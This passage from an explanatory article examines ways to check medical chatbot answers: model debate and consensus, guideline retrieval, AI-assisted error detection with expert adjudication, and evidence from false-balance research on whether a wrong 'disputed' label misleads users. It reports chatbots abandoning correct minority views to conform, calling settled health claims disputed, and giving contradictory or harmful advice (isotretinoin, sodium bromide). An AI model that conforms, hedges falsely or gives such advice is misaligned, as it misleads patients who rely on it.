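In a debate, models read one another's answers and can revise their own. According to *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), earlier experiments show that the benefit of debate depends on the task, the rules and the method used for comparison. Asking one model repeatedly sometimes works better with the same computing budget. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites one experiment in which debate was no more accurate than independent answers combined in the same way, and another that suggests models give up correct minority views to conform.

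Wang and colleagues' system has a similar weakness. When its eight answers disagree, it retrieves documents about the disagreement, shows the model the earlier answers and asks again, for up to eight rounds. The instructions explicitly push the model towards agreement. On MedQA, answers agreed on immediately were wrong 13.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for those that took until the fourth round. The questions that take longest are probably the hardest, so this doesn't prove that discussion causes errors. But someone who sees only the final vote can't tell how many rounds it took to reach agreement.

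A more structured exchange between models may help. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other*, having models review one another's reasoning consistently beat a simple vote.

Comparing models' reasons can also show how little reasoning they share when they agree. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that pairs of models gave the same answer to clinical questions 81% of the time, but the overlap between the clinical concepts they cited was only about 9%. Two explanations that each cite six concepts, with one in common, would have a 9% overlap. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) raises the same concern about medical debates between models.

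Conflicting reasons are worth looking into, but different reasons aren't always a bad sign, because two doctors can reach the same correct diagnosis from different symptoms. Matching reasons offer little reassurance. In Wang and colleagues' test on MedQA, a score for how well explanations supported each other ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 59% of the time, barely better than guessing.

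### Giving models guidelines to read

A system can also retrieve relevant documents before a model answers. *RAG-X* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which retrieval multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.35. That would raise a model's accuracy from 80% to about 84%.

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues found less benefit from retrieval in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026). They tested five open models on ten medical datasets, and retrieval usually changed the results by only one or two points. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.8% on multiple-choice questions without documents and between 77.3% and 80.9% with them. In most tests, it made little difference whether the documents were research abstracts or answers from an internet forum. The researchers suspect the models use the documents poorly. The largest model had 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and all five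 are old by now, so current chatbots may do better.

Guidelines can still make an answer easier to check. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system that gives nurses and midwives in Zanzibar answers linked to passages from medical guidelines. Adding the passages slightly lowered answer quality, more so for larger models, perhaps because their training already covered the material and the passages were a distraction. The developers kept the passages so that clinicians could check each claim against the guideline it came from. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) found a similar trade-off in biomedical claim verification. Human raters judged answers with retrieved evidence to be better supported and more useful, but models with extra training on the task gave correct verdicts more often.

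Agreement between models is also harder to interpret if they all read the same documents, since the shared source may be why they agree. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 169 radiology questions, first alone and then with an evidence report that was identical for every model. With the report, average accuracy rose from 74% to 81%, and the median share of models choosing the most popular answer rose from 85% to 97%. Agreement on a correct answer increased for 95 questions, while agreement on a wrong answer increased for 11.

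In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) present a system that searches several sources from different perspectives and shows where they disagree. Pooling the evidence improved claim verification in tests with five models.

### Models that find errors and people who judge them

People can also use a second model to point out possible mistakes, then decide for themselves whether it is right. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tried this on chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers first marked factual errors in the answers, passage by passage. GPT-5 then searched the same passages for errors. Where these judgements conflicted, the researchers asked an adjudicator to read the competing comments and decide. Medical experts drew on their training, while professional fact-checkers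 looked for published evidence.

A typical first reader found only about 20% of the errors that the adjudicators confirmed. GPT-5 found 71% of the errors confirmed by the medical experts and 80% of those confirmed by the fact-checkers, and about 90% of the passages it flagged contained an error. These figures somewhat favour GPT-5, because the adjudicated cases included its own findings and the adjudicators read its comments. It did worse in new runs but still found far more errors than a single reader.

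Agreement between human readers can also mislead. Without adjudication, GPT-5 would have looked useless. When it was measured only against passages on which all the first readers agreed, 2% of its flags counted as correct, because those readers had all missed many of the same errors.

Adjudication didn't produce certainty either. Two medical experts judging the same passage disagreed 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. The adjudicators mostly saw contentious passages, so they would probably agree more often on a random sample.

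Cecil and Freedman also applied the method to MedExpert, a collection of chatbot answers that experts had already checked. New medical experts confirmed an error in 78% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged but the original experts had passed. Some of these errors were minor or outside the scope of the original check, but one concerned how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a prenatal test.

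### What a user can copy

Most of these methods have a simple version that anyone can try, although researchers have tested the full versions and not the home ones.

| Method | What a user can do | What needs a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Ask each one separately, without showing it the others' answers | Measure which models work well together |
| Counter-evidence | Ask for a web search for evidence against the verdict | Repeat the probe and score the results |
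| Abstention | Treat the question as unanswered and ask a professional | Certify an error rate using known answers |
| Retrieval | Open the guideline that the chatbot cites | Select the documents and build the search |
| Adjudication | Show a doubtful passage to a doctor or pharmacist | Recruit several experts to judge many passages |

Asking "are you sure?" probably won't help if the chatbot finds no new evidence, because the devil's-advocate instruction alone changed none of the 746 answers. It is also better to ask about one specific claim at a time, since in *RELIANCE* most models did much worse at finding the errors in a whole video than at checking a particular statement.

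*Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) offers prompts that patients can copy. One tells the chatbot to judge whether a statement is true, give its reasons and cite sources. Another asks it to find contradictions. On 20 statements about medicines, GPT-4o agreed with three pharmacists every time. That is encouraging, but with only 20 statements, the true error rate could still be as high as about 16%.

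The researchers also tried the prompts on a made-up case, a woman who takes isotretinoin for acne and thinks she may be pregnant. The drug can seriously harm a fetus. GPT-4o's answer included instructions both to stop taking it after a positive pregnancy test and to stop immediately. Its own check for contradictions missed the conflict. The pharmacists advised stopping at once, without waiting for a test or an appointment.

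## What harm can a wrong "disputed" do?

In nearly all the unanimous errors in the HSE test, the models wrongly called a settled statement disputed. This seems less dangerous than giving bad advice about isotretinoin. How much harm it does depends on what people conclude from the label and what they do next.

One view is that "disputed" is a safe mistake. A wrong "true" or "false" may end a user's search, while "disputed" leaves the question open and gives the user a reason to ask a doctor. If the doctor then corrects the error, the only harm is the trouble of an appointment. A chatbot can't examine anyone, so it should arguably lean towards caution, because asking a pharmacist an unnecessary question is better than taking a harmful remedy.

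In Galanina's article, Beskromny agrees that most of the errors didn't look like confident harmful advice, but he warns that the "disputed" label can make a medical myth look like a scientific debate. Most people can't judge medical studies for themselves, so they rely on what they think doctors believe. A user who reads "disputed" may conclude that doctors disagree and see little point in asking one, since another might say the opposite. If three chatbots give the same label, the supposed debate looks even more real.

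### True statements and false ones

Suppose the statement is "flu vaccination lowers the risk of severe flu", which is true. A user who gets "disputed" may put off vaccination until the experts agree, and may catch flu while still unvaccinated.

If the statement is "homeopathic pills cure flu", which is false, "disputed" suggests that the pills might work and are worth a try. A user who buys them wastes some money, and may also harm their health if they take the pills instead of a treatment that works.

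The effect also depends on what the user believed beforehand. Suppose "disputed" moves everyone halfway towards 50%. Someone who gave the pills a 10% chance of working would give them 30%, which is worse. Someone who was 90% sure they worked would drop to 70%, an improvement, but a smaller one than a clear "false" should produce. Galanina does not report how many of the 26 statements wrongly called disputed were true, so it is unclear which kind of harm would be more common.

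### What readers conclude from two-sided accounts

The closest evidence comes from research on false balance in journalism. In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly gave 320 undergraduates one of four news articles. One presented claims for and against the discredited link between vaccines and autism, two others each presented only one side, and the fourth was unrelated to health. Students who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe, thought that experts were less certain, and were less likely to plan to vaccinate their future children.

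In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), the same researchers used a similar design with 327 people. Readers of the balanced article were again less certain that vaccines do not cause autism. A statistical analysis linked this uncertainty to their belief that medical experts disagree, which is the mechanism Beskromny has in mind.

A newspaper article, however, contains arguments for the myth, which may persuade readers on their own. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, came closer to isolating the effect of apparent disagreement. He showed participants a table of how many experts on a panel took each side, using film reviews in some studies and economic questions in others. Some participants also read one comment from each side and knew how he had chosen the comments. They distinguished less sharply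 between questions on which experts largely agreed and questions on which experts were split than participants who saw only the table, even though both groups had the full count. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

The word "disputed" alone doesn't even give a count of the experts on each side. A chatbot that justifies the label by citing one study for each side comes close to repeating Koehler's experiment without the table of counts.

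Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested how televised debates affect people's intention to get vaccinated. They told students in Germany about an invented disease, dysomeria, and a recommended vaccine against it, then showed them a mock discussion between vaccine deniers and supporters of the science. None of the students knew the disease, so they were in much the same position as someone checking an unfamiliar health claim. In three experiments with 887 people in total, the students' intention to get vaccinated fell after the discussion.

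Inviting five supporters and one denier, instead of three of each, did not reliably reduce the damage. A rebuttal helped more. With other factors set aside, it accounted for about 8% and 13% of the variation in how intentions changed in the two larger experiments, compared with about 4% and 2% for a general warning about false balance. A chatbot that wrongly answers "disputed" might therefore do less harm if it also explains clearly why the myth is wrong.

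Other results are weaker. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* found that falsely balanced articles on climate change slightly lowered readers' estimates of how many scientists agree. The effect was roughly *d* = 0.24, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. The articles had no significant effect on readers' own acceptance of climate change or their support for climate policy. Koehler also cites an experiment in which adding a dissenting expert's comment had no reliable effect on how certain readers thought the science was.

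### Does it matter what people think experts believe?

False balance seems to change what people think experts believe more reliably than it changes people's own opinions. Researchers have tested the link between the two by telling people how many experts agree.

Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, did this with 696 psychology students in New Zealand. Most read a single sentence stating that either 97% or 63% of scientists agree that humans cause climate change, or that genetically modified food is safe to eat. The 63% version resembles a "disputed" verdict, since it signals disagreement without giving any arguments. Students estimated the level of agreement before and after:

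| Message | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| 97% of climate scientists agree | 79% | 92% |
| 63% of climate scientists agree | 79% | 67% |
| 97% of food scientists agree | 57% | 87% |
| 63% of food scientists agree | 64% | 64% |

The drop from 79% to 67% is a large effect (*d* = 0.92). In the last row, the average barely moved, but the standard deviation of the estimates shrank from 24 points to 9, so many students who had started well above or below 63% must have moved towards it. This is the pull towards the middle that could make "disputed" harmful to one user and helpful to another. But the students had to type in the percentage right after reading it, so some may simply have remembered the number. Genetically modified food was also one of the five HSE topics.

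*Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015) tested the opposite message, that scientists agree, on 206 American adults. Some saw a pie chart stating that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe, that all parents should have to vaccinate their children, or both. They believed less in a link between vaccines and autism (*d* = 0.55), worried less about vaccine risks (*d* = 0.31) and supported vaccination more (*d* = 0.44) than the control group did. The control group had only 43 people, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

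Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, got a different result in two larger experiments, with 612 and 1,051 Polish adults. Telling participants that 97% of medical scientists consider COVID-19 vaccines safe raised their estimates of agreement by about 10 percentage points, and in the one experiment with a follow-up, most of the increase remained a week later. But it had no consistent effect on attitudes to the vaccines, and in the second experiment the researchers found no effect on intentions to get one. They ran the experiments in December 2021 and June 2022, when Poles had been able to get vaccinated for months and many had probably made up their minds.

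*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that started earlier, in March 2021, when most Czechs could not yet get the vaccine. Of 9,650 doctors surveyed, 89% trusted the approved vaccines. When 2,101 members of the public guessed this figure, their average guess was 61% and the most common was 50%. The researchers showed half of these people the doctors' real answers. Two weeks later, this group's estimates of doctors' trust were 5 percentage points higher than the control group's, and the share who intended to get vaccinated was about 3 percentage points higher. More of them also reported getting vaccinated, and the difference persisted during the nine months of follow-up.

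The timing may explain why the Czech message worked and the Polish one didn't, though Czarnek and Kossowska also suggest that people may care more about what practising doctors think than about what medical researchers think. If timing is the reason, a wrong "disputed" would do the most harm on new questions, before people have formed firm opinions.

The Czech guesses also suggest a less visible harm. Many people already believed that doctors were evenly split, and a chatbot that tells them a vaccine's benefit is disputed misses a chance to correct that error. If the correction would have raised the share of people who intend to get vaccinated by the same 3 points, then missing it would mean 30,000 fewer people intending to get vaccinated for every million who asked.

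### Honest uncertainty is different

Some experimental evidence supports the view that caution is safe. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, people read either a certain-sounding or an uncertain-sounding announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. At first, the two groups were equally willing to get vaccinated (*d* = 0.01). After both groups read conflicting information, willingness fell more among those who had seen the certain version.

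*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* describes an experiment with 2,928 unvaccinated British adults. One message said only that the vaccines were safe and effective, while a balanced one included their efficacy, the frequency of side effects and what remained uncertain. The balanced message did not damage trust.

Both studies are good reasons for chatbots to admit real uncertainty, but not to invent it. The balanced British message still gave readers efficacy figures and corrected likely misunderstandings. A chatbot can do the same by answering "true" and then describing the side effects. If it answers "disputed", it withholds the main answer and leaves the reason for the doubt unclear.

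### Do people go to a doctor?

The view that "disputed" is a safe answer also assumes that people respond sensibly to caution. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues tested how well people use chatbots for medical decisions. Nearly 1,300 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* lists gallstones, a new mother's exhaustion and a headache after a night of drinking among them. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any other source.

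Макарова reports in *Почему ИИ не подскажет вам правильный диагноз* (2026), an article on the Russian site Hi-News, that the chatbots identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers tested them alone. People using them identified it in fewer than 34.5%. Participants left out important details and often overlooked the correct diagnosis when a chatbot mentioned it. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, participants chose the right action, such as calling a GP or going to an urgent clinic, less than 44% of the time. The control group did about as well.

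Even when the task was to decide where to seek help, most choices were wrong, so it is risky to assume that people who see "disputed" will go to a doctor. The scenarios were about symptoms, though, and a verdict on a general claim may be easier to understand than a long conversation. All three models are also old by now.

People don't always check a doubtful answer. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 American adults follow a scripted conversation that included false claims, with a health assistant called Aida. An article in the Russian newspaper *Vek* (2026) describes two versions of Aida, a plain one and a chatty one that made small talk and referred back to earlier details. People trusted the chatty one more, mainly because it seemed less mechanical, though they did not consider it more accurate.

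Some participants could also verify the information by pressing a button, and 61 of the 122 who were free to choose did so. Those who verified it found Aida's information much less credible, whereas a button that did not work made almost no difference. A "disputed" verdict might prompt more people to check than Aida's confident claims did, but the experiment did not test this.

### An experiment that would settle it

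Harm of this kind is hard to observe outside an experiment. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment and could never retrieve the conversation. Someone who skips a vaccination because three chatbots called its benefit disputed may never become a patient whom doctors can ask about it.

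None of the experiments described here showed people several matching chatbot answers. Researchers could do so by giving every participant one true and one false health statement, both settled, and randomly assigning people to five groups:

| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| 1 | No chatbot answer |
| 2 | One chatbot answering "disputed" |
| 3 | Three chatbots answering "disputed" |
| 4 | Three chatbots answering "I can't tell, ask a doctor or pharmacist" |
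| 5 | Three chatbots giving the correct verdict |

Before and after, participants would rate how likely each statement is to be true and estimate what share of doctors agree with it. They would also say what they planned to do next. A month later, the researchers would ask what they had done, and only then reveal the correct answers to those who had seen a wrong label. About 2,000 participants would give the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.2 between any two groups.

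Comparing the second and third groups would show how much agreement adds. It may add less than expected, since extra speakers made little difference in the debates Schmid and colleagues tested. Comparing the third and fourth would separate the effect of an apparent scientific debate from the effect of a chatbot expressing doubt itself.

If people in the third group consulted a doctor more often than those in the first and ended up with more accurate beliefs, "disputed" would be a fairly safe mistake. If they came to think that doctors were split and asked nobody, Beskromny would be right. The effect could also differ between the two statements. "Disputed" might put people off a useful vaccine but do little to persuade them to try a useless remedy.
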